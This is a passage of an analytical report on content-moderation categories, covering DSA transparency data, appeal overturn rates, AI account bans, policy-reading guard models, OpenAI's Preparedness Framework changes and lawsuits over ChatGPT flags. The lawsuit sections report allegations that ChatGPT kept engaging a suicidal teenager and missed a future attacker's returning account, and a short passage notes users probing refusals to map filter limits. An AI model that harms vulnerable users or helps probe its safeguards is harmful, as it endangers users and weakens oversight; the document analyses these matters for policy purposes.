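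The researchers drew 100 different statements at random and divided five of TikTok's policy documents into 124 passages. For each statement, two legal research assistants independently chose the passage that fitted best. Their agreement averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the assistants rated the statements 3.4 out of 4 for clear language, but only 2.2 for explaining why the content broke the rule.

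The low agreement between the assistants probably makes the task look harder than it is for users. TikTok repeats some rules in several documents, so two assistants could choose different passages about the minimum age and both be right. The assistants also couldn't see the removed content. For one statement about gambling, one assistant chose a general passage on gambling and the other chose a list of things that branded content may not promote. The user would know whether the video was an advert, which would help them tell which passage applied.

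The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database leaves out information on how to appeal because it matters only to the user. Almost all the assistants' ratings in the study recorded that the statements didn't explain how to appeal. This result needs a correction because TikTok may have included the explanation in its notices to users.

Esser and Spanakis also tested software that searches for the matching passage. Their best method ranked an appropriate passage first for 71 percent of statements and in the top five for 89 percent. Such software could help a user who has only a stock explanation. The platform shouldn't need the software, since it ought to know which rule it applied and could link to it in the notice.

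Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's hardest moderation decisions, recommended in January 2021 that Facebook always tell users the specific rule it was enforcing. Meta began doing this for hate speech in English, and later extended it to other languages and to its rules on bullying and dangerous organisations. A Facebook user may therefore get a better explanation than Facebook's uniform entries in the EU database suggest.

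### Overturn rates by policy area

An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer rejects. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in about 2,900 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them. The rates vary a lot between policy areas, and between posts that platforms removed and posts they left up.

| Policy area | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Left-up posts reviewed | Overturned |
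|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | 45 | 80% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% | 79 | 37% |

For restricted goods, the reviewers rejected most of the removals but none of the decisions to leave a post up, which suggests that platforms enforce those rules too broadly. Combining the two columns obscures this pattern because it gives an overturn rate of 55 percent, close to the average of 59 percent. For hate speech, platforms seem to make mistakes in both directions, so making the rule stricter or looser would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Narrower categories might show that platforms remove too many jokes about football clubs and too few comparisons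 of people to animals.

There is rarely enough data to judge how well platforms enforce rules on a single type of harm. The reviewers examined only 18 removals under suicide and self-harm rules and overturned 10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overturn rate runs from about 34 to 75 percent, so the platforms could be doing quite well or very badly.

An overturn rate also covers only the decisions people choose to dispute, so it doesn't measure the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong. The three civil society groups, which focus on hate speech, submitted more than 1,000 of the left-up posts. The reviewers sided with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, in 84 percent of its cases. This is good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech in Slovak, but not that they misjudge 84 percent of all Slovak posts.

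Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate also depends on how it counts cases in which it never received the content. These made up 72 percent of its decisions, and it usually decided them in the user's favour by default. Counting those default decisions as ordinary reversals would raise the rate from 59 percent to 88 percent.

These figures don't show whether a specific reason helps users win appeals, because Appeals Centre Europe doesn't break down its results by what the platform told the user. A platform could find out by randomly giving some users the broad category and others the exact rule, then comparing how many appealed and how many succeeded. More successful appeals would be a good sign only if the reviewers didn't know which notice each user had received.

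### Banned AI accounts

A user banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can appeal to the company, but probably can't insist on an outside review under the DSA. The European Commission defines a hosting service as one that stores information for its users, and an online platform as one that also makes that information available to the public. A chatbot that saves conversations might count as a hosting service, in which case Article 17 could require the company to give reasons for a ban. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, and a chatbot whose conversations are private doesn't fit that definition.

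Bans are also harder to explain than removals. A platform can point to the post it removed, while an AI company may ban someone because of several conversations over many weeks. Suppose a novelist loses her account for "self-harm" after writing scenes about a suicidal character. If the company had given the reason as "instructions for suicide" and listed the dates of the conversations, she could point out that none of the scenes described a method. But she may no longer be able to open those conversations, so the company would have to send her the relevant passages.

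Social media suspensions suggest that appeals are hard to review without that evidence. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but reviewed the content in fewer than 150. It asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but sometimes the platform replies that it can't find the post, or sends only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

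The most common reason given for these suspensions was a violation of "account policies", which is hardly more specific than saying that the user broke a rule. The reviewers could examine only a few cases, and they overturned about a third of those suspensions. That rate may not apply to AI services, but AI companies also need to keep the evidence, because they can't properly review a ban if they have kept the flag and deleted the conversation.

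Totals for bans and appeals can hide poor performance in one category, just as overall test scores can. Suppose an AI company bans 1 million accounts, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 2,000 bans. It has reversed 4 percent of appealed bans and 0.2 percent of all bans. These rates are low, but most of the banned accounts could be spam accounts whose owners never appeal. If 5,000 of the bans were for self-harm, 1,000 of those users appealed and 400 won, the company reversed 40 percent of appealed bans in that category.

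To publish this, the company has to record a category for each ban. A moderation classifier like OpenAI's could supply a first label, but a reviewer would have to check that the label matched the reason for the ban.

An AI company also needs a way to handle complaints that it failed to act. If a user reports that a chatbot encouraged her to kill herself, and the company replies that it found no violation, she should be able to ask which rule it applied. About 39 percent of the eligible disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received came from people who wanted a platform to remove something, so an appeals system open only to banned users would miss many mistakes.

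### Evasion and confusion

Operators reasonably worry that specific reasons will help people evade the rules. If a fraudster learns that a filter caught the phrase "guaranteed returns", he can write "certain profits" next time. Someone seeking help with a nerve agent could use a series of precise refusals to find the filter's limits.

An operator can name the rule without revealing how it detected the violation. If a notice cites "promoting a fraudulent investment", a fraudster learns nothing new, but an honest financial adviser knows what to dispute. The DSA already lets operators withhold reasons from bulk commercial spammers, who are among the people with the strongest motive to test what gets past detection. For the most dangerous requests to AI models, the operator could tell the user only the parent category and show the full evidence to an independent reviewer. This would weaken the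 user's appeal, but someone outside the company would still check the decision.

*Between Click and Consequence* (2025), a study by the German civil society organisation Das NETTZ, tested the other objection, that users can't cope with many categories. It showed 2,040 platform users content that courts had found criminal and had them try to report it through copies of the forms on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Overall, 73 percent chose a suitable category.

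Of the users who chose to report a post as illegal, 27 percent gave up on the form, compared with 4 percent of those reporting under the platform's own rules. Few users took the legal route, and they may have differed from the rest, so the categories may not explain the whole gap. But about a quarter of all those who gave up felt overwhelmed by the options. One Das NETTZ interviewee called the list overloaded and said that "you just click 'Other'" when in doubt.

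Experts have similar doubts. *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin, 2025) describes 12 interviews with regulators and people who report content professionally. One participant called it "wildly ambitious" to expect users to know the law, and a regulator said that even lawyers struggle to decide whether some posts are criminal. None of the participants knew, until the researchers showed them, that Facebook uses different forms for reporting illegal content in different EU countries.

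These are good reasons to give a short list of categories to people who report posts. They matter much less for notices, because the recipient doesn't have to choose a category. The football fan needs to understand "dehumanising comparison of a protected group", but he never has to see the other 200 categories. A platform can let people report a post as "hateful" or "dangerous", have trained staff choose the narrow category, and explain that category to the post's author in plain language.

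## Changing the categories

A successful appeal sometimes shows that the rule was wrong, not the moderator. Suppose a platform bans "dehumanising comparisons" without mentioning sport, and football fans keep winning appeals. If the platform files these removals under their own category, its policy team can read the reversed decisions, notice that most concern football, and add a sentence explaining that a club's supporters aren't a protected group, without changing the rules on slurs and threats. If the platform files everything under "hate speech", someone first has to sort the reversals by hand to find the faulty rule.

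This is a good argument for narrow categories, but rules are rarely as separate as it requires. Some posts that no longer count as dehumanising comparisons may now count as harassment, so the operator also has to retest the neighbouring rules.

The larger problem is that whenever an operator splits, merges, removes or redefines a category, its new statistics no longer measure the same thing as its old ones. An operator with 300 leaf categories can fix more rules individually than one with 10, but it also has more trends that a change could interrupt.

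### Guard models that read the policy

How fast an operator can revise a rule also depends on its software. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers build a traditional moderation classifier by labelling thousands of examples under a fixed policy and training the classifier to separate safe from unsafe. Because the classifier receives only the labels and not the policy, adding the policy team's sentence about football means that the developers have to relabel the affected examples, probably collect new ones, and train the classifier again.

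OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download, to avoid this. The developer supplies a written policy with each message, and the model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. To change a rule, the developer edits the text. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can update policies on its live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

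Roblox Guard also takes its taxonomy from the instructions it receives. Nandwana and colleagues trained it on about 384,000 examples, some from three public data sets and others written by language models. They kept each data set's own categories and definitions instead of converting them to one list, so that the model would learn to apply different taxonomies. They compared it with six other models. The scores below are F1 scores, as percentages.

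| Test set | Roblox Guard | Six other models | Roblox Guard trained only on public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own policy | 79.6 | 3.5 to 66.3 | 20.3 |
| ToxicChat (real chatbot prompts) | 79.1 | 50.9 to 75.7 | 74.8 |
| XSTest (excessive caution) | 86.4 | 82.6 to 94.9 | 77.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.3 | 70.4 to 82.1 | 49.2 |

The first row doesn't show that the model can apply an unfamiliar policy, because Roblox had used its policy document to generate training prompts. Without the machine-written data, the score fell to 20.3, though that version also had about 174,000 fewer training examples, which may account for some of the fall. The other rows are better tests, because Roblox didn't train on those data sets. Roblox Guard came first of seven on ToxicChat, sixth on XSTest and last on OpenAI's set, though only just behind GPT-4o.

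Roblox's test set also can't show how well a model handles many of the narrower rules. Eight of its 22 harm categories have fewer than ten examples, and intellectual property has one.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 percent of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6 percent. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2 percent, and the larger model without the extra training reached 32.5 percent.

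These scores are less bad than they sound. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that scored 46.3 percent overall would be right about 93 percent of the time on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the actual accuracy per policy. Still, more than half of the inputs got at least one wrong label, which matters to an operator that publishes counts for every category.

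OpenAI lists two main limits. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a reasoning model, and running a reasoning model on every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines in areas such as biology and self-harm. But OpenAI still has to retrain these classifiers if a new rule covers messages they don't pick out, because Safety Reasoner never receives those messages.

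OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy, so an auditor can't treat it as proof that the model applied the current rule.

A developer could test a revision by running the same 1,000 messages before and after changing one sentence of a policy, and checking that the verdicts changed only where they should. Neither company reports this test, which would matter most for revision. After the football amendment, for example, the model should stop flagging insults to rival fans but still flag comparisons of Black players to monkeys.

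### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring and containing abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. The original version tracked four categories and graded the risk in each from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), changed three of those categories.

| Original tracked category | From April 2025 |
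|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats | Biological and chemical still tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to a research list |
| Model autonomy | Split: AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list |
| Persuasion | Removed from both lists |

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which ones they fail. The most likely is severity, because the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a campaign that swung an election might cause neither. OpenAI also argued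 that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would address these risks through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, described the inclusion of persuasion as one of the best features of the original framework and objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept it on the research list.

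OpenAI's reason is coherent, since political advertising is an odd fit for a framework about mass-casualty risks. But the removal also ended a promise to outsiders, who under the original framework could look for a persuasion rating and compare it with the previous model's. Under the second version, OpenAI promises to publish capability tests for each tracked category and, where feasible, summaries of its findings on the research list, but it promises neither for persuasion. Outsiders can still read OpenAI's rules and its reports on the influence operations it caught, but a small number of caught operations could mean either that few people tried or that OpenAI missed most attempts.

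Splitting the model autonomy category was probably an improvement, because OpenAI measures self-improvement and self-replication with different tests. But it means nobody can extend the old autonomy ratings past April 2025. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from every category because it hadn't used them in practice. Under the old scale, a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity would have changed a model's rating, but now the rating would stay below "High" throughout.

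A category close to persuasion returned in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. "Harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations, is one of the framework's four categories, as the code requires. OpenAI sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

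That fits poorly with the code's requirement for measurable tiers on all four risks. The public document only summarises the framework OpenAI keeps for the code, so the full version may contain such tiers. An outsider can check that OpenAI recognises manipulation as a risk, but has no published tier against which to judge a model.

The two documents also define severe harm differently. The newer one includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below the older threshold. Both documents cover cyber risks, but OpenAI may not mean the same thing by the term in each.

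The Preparedness Framework itself still has no persuasion category. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the second document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives ratings under the framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but the plans it described concern monitoring, alignment and security. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

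### Hate speech in Meta's risk report

Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* compares the written assessments of systemic risk that large platforms submitted under the DSA in 2025. According to this summary, Meta moved hate speech under broader categories, softened its language on enforcement and made its civil rights structures less visible. Google and YouTube replaced established terms about misinformation with less charged ones, while TikTok disclosed more about hate speech than before. Digital Watch links the American companies' changes to US politics.

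Digital Watch doesn't name Meta's broader categories, so its account doesn't show how much information disappeared. When a report assesses hate speech under its own heading, a reader can look up how serious the company considers the risk and what it does about it, then compare both with the previous year. Once hate speech is part of a broader heading, the reader has to search for this information and can find it only if Meta still discusses hate speech separately.

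Outsiders can also track Meta's moderation through the EU's common reporting template and the EU's moderation database. Both have a category for illegal or harmful speech that Meta can't rename, and Meta's totals in the two roughly agree, unlike those of YouTube or Snapchat. Someone who suspects that Meta is enforcing its hate speech rules less can therefore look for a fall in those counts. The counts don't show how Meta judges the risk or why it chose its measures, which the risk report is meant to explain.

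A change of vocabulary causes a similar problem for anyone who studies these reports by searching for words. If YouTube mentions "misinformation" half as often as last year, it may be doing less about false claims, or it may only be calling them something else.

### TikTok's switch in October 2023

The EU database opened on 25 September 2023. On 24 October, TikTok appears to have switched from filing most of its decisions under "illegal or harmful speech" to filing them under "scope of platform service". Checkstep noticed the change in a chart of TikTok's records and wondered whether the company wanted to hide how much harmful speech it removed, but offered no evidence of a motive.

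The records from those months are consistent with such a switch. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed the first 100 days of records from eight social networks, including about 185 million from TikTok. Over the whole period, TikTok's most common category was "scope of platform service", which included nudity, banned goods, age restrictions and language requirements. TikTok added no keywords that might have shown which of these applied.

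The same category was the most common one for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, so TikTok may simply have been correcting its first attempt at matching its own rules to the EU's list. Other companies were still working on this matching. YouTube gave "other" as the keyword in about 83 percent of its records and explained that it hadn't finished.

Before the switch, an outsider could count the TikTok decisions filed as illegal or harmful speech, though that category was broad and TikTok may have been overusing it. Afterwards, the outsider would see a sudden fall in that count but couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed fewer such posts or only changed how it labelled them. The 100-day totals combine 29 days before the switch with 71 days from the switch onwards, so they don't describe either period well.

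After the switch, another field in TikTok's records based on its own terms still named the rule broken, such as "Harassment and Bullying", so an outsider could recover some of the lost detail. The July 2025 revision of the database removed "scope of platform service", which created another break in the series.

### The comparability ratio

Statisticians who count causes of death have a standard remedy for such breaks. They classify deaths with an international list of diseases that the World Health Organization revises from time to time. When the list changes, they take one set of death certificates and code it twice, under the old list and the new one. For each cause of death, the comparability ratio is

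*C* = (count under the new list) / (count under the old list).

When the United States moved to the tenth revision in 1999, statisticians recoded deaths from 1996 and found a ratio of about 0.7 for influenza and pneumonia. Under the new rules, they attributed about 30% fewer of the same deaths to those illnesses. Without the ratio, the change would have looked like a sudden, large improvement in pneumonia treatment.

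The same calculation works for harm categories. Suppose a platform narrows its definition of hate speech, and reviewers who recode a sample find that 1,000 cases under the old definition become 700 under the new one, a ratio of 0.7. If the platform reported 1,000 cases last year and 700 this year, nothing has improved, because the new definition would have produced 700 last year too. A count of 630 this year would be a real fall of 10 percent, although the published figures would show a fall of 37 percent. A count of 770 would be a real rise of 10 percent, although the published figures would show a fall of 23 percent.

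The reviewers have to recode a sample of all the platform's content, including posts the old definition didn't cover. If they recode only the old hate speech cases, they will miss any posts the new definition adds, and the ratio can't exceed 1.

The ratio also doesn't show where the missing 300 cases went. The platform may have moved them to harassment, in which case it still removes them, or it may have decided to allow them. Only the second is a change of policy, but both give a ratio of 0.7. An operator should therefore publish the full cross-tabulation, a table showing how many cases moved from each old category to each new one.

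Estimates are again less precise for small categories. If 700 of 1,000 old cases keep their label, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 0.67 to 0.73. If 35 of 50 do, the interval is about 0.56 to 0.81, which is too wide to adjust a trend with much confidence. An operator that splits one leaf into five needs a much larger sample than one that renames a parent category. The operator can continue the parent's total without a ratio if every case stays within that parent.

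TikTok could easily have applied this remedy by coding a few thousand decisions under both categories and publishing the result, since it filed an average of about 1.8 million records a day in those months. Meta could have added a short table to its risk report showing what had happened to each of the previous year's headings.

For persuasion, the ratio would be zero, because OpenAI removed the category without putting another in its place. The nearest equivalent would have been to keep running and publishing the old persuasion tests for a year or so. Outsiders could then have judged whether the replacement measures were keeping up with the models' abilities.

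### Whether AI developers publish a bridge

No major AI developer appears to publish comparability ratios for its harm categories. OpenAI often reruns older models on its current tests, which lets readers compare models but doesn't connect the current categories to the previous ones.

OpenAI came closer in its October 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, which gave the same models' results on an old and a new set of tests that divide harms differently. These are the scores for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger guard model. A higher score means fewer unsafe responses.

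| Old test | Score | Nearest new tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, threats and extremism combined | 0.996 | Non-violent hate | 0.895 |
| | | Threatening hate | 0.898 |
| | | Threatening harassment | 0.832 |
| | | Extremism | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, intent and instructions combined | 0.995 | Self-harm intent | 0.950 |
| | | Self-harm instructions | 0.910 |
| Non-violent illicit advice | 1.000 | Non-violent illicit advice | 0.692 |

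This is useful because a reader who saw only the old score for illicit advice and then the new one might have concluded that the model had become much worse, when it was the same model. The table also shows differences between kinds of hate that the combined score did not show.

But OpenAI changed the conversations along with the categories. It made the new tests harder, with longer exchanges that resemble real use, because recent models scored close to the maximum on the old ones. The category in the last row has the same name on both sides but a gap of 0.308, which means much of the difference must come from the conversations or the grading. To isolate the effect of the new categories, OpenAI would have to sort one set of conversations under both the old and new lists. It said it planned to stop publishing the old set, so readers would no longer be able to make even this comparison for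 new models.

Guard models that take the policy as input should make a proper bridge between old and new categories much cheaper. A developer could run 10,000 stored conversations through gpt-oss-safeguard under the old policy and again under the new one, then cross-tabulate the labels. OpenAI has already done part of this for another purpose. When it tested the model on a moderation data set from 2022, it used its current policies but had to adapt one of them to account for later changes.

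The model's mistakes would affect the ratio, especially if it handled one policy better than the other, so human reviewers would need to check a random sample of conversations, and preferably extra cases where the two labels differ. The developer could then publish the table without releasing any conversations, and an auditor could verify it by confidentially relabelling a few hundred of them.

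## What a flag shows the operator knew

Stored flags can become evidence against the operator. If a company's software marked a user's messages as suicidal for months, her family can argue that the company knew she was in danger. A stored label of "unsafe" would prove much less. A cautious company lawyer might therefore object to fine categories, on the following argument:

1. A specific flag shows that the operator knew of a specific danger.
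2. An operator that knows of a danger, and has the power to reduce it, may have a legal duty to act.
3. Finer categories therefore add to the failures for which an operator may be liable.
4. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their categories coarse.

Two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI test the first two steps.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. It says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation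 with him, although it could block requests for copyrighted text.

What the flags prove depends partly on when the software made them. The lawyers allege that OpenAI tracked the conversations in real time, but they also cite a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that any developer can use. If OpenAI stored the 377 flags as the messages arrived, they show what its systems had recorded before the user died, but if someone ran the messages through the classifier afterwards, they show only what OpenAI could have found out.

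"Self-harm" is also a broad label that could cover a student's questions about a sad novel. OpenAI's classifier has a narrower category for self-harm intent, and 377 flags for intent would be much better evidence of a crisis. It also matters who wrote the flagged messages, because Raine's could show that he was in danger, while the chatbot's could show that the product was making things worse. A score of 90 percent measures the classifier's confidence about the text, not the writer's chance of coming to harm.

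According to the lawyers, the last image Raine uploaded, a few hours before his death, scored 0 percent for self-harm. An operator that judged each item separately would have had no reason to act on that image. The earlier flags gave a reason to act, but only if a person or a program added them up for each user. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed the crisis.

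Raine's parents also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". If that is right, OpenAI's classifier still had a precise label for self-harm after its policy had dropped its firm rule on the subject.

OpenAI replied in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. This is mainly an argument about causation. The referrals may even help the parents show knowledge, since software that repeatedly told him to get help was evidently detecting signs of danger. OpenAI could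 still answer that an automatic reply does not mean an employee knew.

No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. Many similar cases in the California state courts now run as one coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025, through systems that scan for misuse such as furthering violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police.

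The dispute is about the severity of the harm, not its type. OpenAI had already filed the account under violence, so a finer list of types would have changed little. OpenAI reported users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it decided that this account did not meet that standard. In practice, OpenAI had two tiers of violent accounts, those it only banned and those it also reported to the police.

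In late February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since made its criteria for reporting accounts to police more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. It said it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* adds that OpenAI said it made the change "several months ago" but did not answer when asked for the exact date.

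If the change really was several months old, it came before the shooting. OpenAI evidently didn't apply the new criteria to this old flag, since the police heard about the account only after the shooting. An operator that lowers a severity threshold should probably review the cases that just missed the old one. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for roughly that in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

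The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after the police had named her. A precise label on the first account did not help once OpenAI had lost track of her.

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. School staff and students filed 30 more on 2 September, according to Chiang (2026) in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued later that month. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal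 recommendation to notify the police about chats that staff had flagged as dangerous.

If the province can prove this, it has much better evidence of knowledge than Raine's parents have described so far. A classifier's score shows only that software sorted a message, while an internal recommendation would show that employees had read the chats, understood the danger and proposed a response.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). That argument is unrelated to what the company knew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but his apology is not an admission that the law required it to.

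Outsiders may soon be able to judge OpenAI's severity decision, which was that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT contained no credible or imminent planning. On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the conversations sealed. The withheld passages could be among the most relevant to judging that decision.

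### When knowledge creates a duty

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime, even if they foresee it. The exceptions mostly depend on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The duty applies if the therapist recognises a serious danger or if a competent therapist would have.

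A chatbot company isn't a therapist, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to persuade a court that its relationship with a user is close enough to create a duty to warn. In another case, about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no such duty, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

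Raine's parents have an easier route because they blame the product itself. One of their claims is strict liability for a defective design, which doesn't depend on what the company knew about their son, so they could win it without any flags. The flags matter more for their negligence claims, where a court asks what a careful company would have done with the information it had.

European law has a more explicit rule. Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than "imminent and credible". If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI might have had to report an account like Van Rootselaar's in Europe.

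Eight American state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states try to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers by citing whistleblowers and other internal critics. They don't need to prove that OpenAI knew about any particular user, so one person's flags would add little.

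Category totals could add a lot to the evidence of what an operator knew. Suppose a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own records showed that flags for self-harm among teenagers had tripled in a year. The states could compare the advertisement with the count. A count of all "unsafe" messages would be much less useful.

### How often a flag is right

The main objection to treating a flag as knowledge is that most flags for rare dangers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and about 100,000 other people, so the share of flags that are right is

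900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%.

These error rates are fairly generous to the classifier. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that a user is planning violence from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. But a company that reported every flagged user to the police would report about 111 innocent people for each one who was planning violence.

A narrower category can make this worse. If the label is "planning an attack this week" and only 100 users fit it, the same classifier finds 90 of them and still flags about 100,000 others. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. A flag for the narrower category is better evidence only if the classifier also raises far fewer false alarms, however exact the label sounds.

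Severity criteria are one way to reduce the false alarms. The invented figures below illustrate the choice OpenAI faced when it changed its rules.

| Users reported to the police | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged users | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Those whose chats suggest a real risk | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |
| Those who discuss a target, means and timing | 200 | 50 | 80% |

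With the strictest test, most reports are right, but the company misses 800 of the 1,000 planners. The flexible test finds 400 more of them but also reports another 5,350 innocent people, about 13 for each additional planner. Some of those people would be novelists, and some would be teenagers who were angry for an evening. A visit from armed police could do them real harm. Someone who looks only at Tumbler Ridge overlooks this harm, because that case shows only the harm that a strict test can fail to prevent.

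The objection is much weaker against human review. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking all 100,900 flagged users takes about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees for a year. A large AI company can afford that. So a flag that is right 0.9 percent of the time can be enough to justify reading the conversation, but not nearly enough to justify calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which the company investigates a limited number of serious cases more deeply and notifies the police only if the risk seems imminent and credible.

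Repeated flags are also better evidence than one. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages, a user who sends 10,000 of them should collect about 10 false flags. Chance is very unlikely to produce 377, but a systematic error could. For example, the classifier might flag a novelist hundreds of times for writing about a suicidal character. A person who read a few pages could usually tell the novelist from a boy in crisis, so the operator's failure to look is harder to excuse after a hundred flags than after one.

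### Whether vague categories protect an operator

The third and fourth steps of the argument rest on the assumption that a company with vaguer labels would have less to answer for, which is doubtful in court. Raine's parents found his conversations by searching his devices, and the text would be just as damaging if OpenAI had labelled all of it "unsafe". Judge Corley's order also concerns the conversations themselves. Coarse labels hide more from a regulator who sees only totals, or a researcher with a public database, than from a plaintiff who has the messages.

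Fine categories can also help the defence. OpenAI's explanation for not calling the police in June 2025 is that it considered the risk and found no credible or imminent planning, which depends on distinguishing levels of severity. A company whose only record was "violence: banned" would have trouble showing that it had considered the question. OpenAI has still been sued, but it can give the court a reason for its decision.

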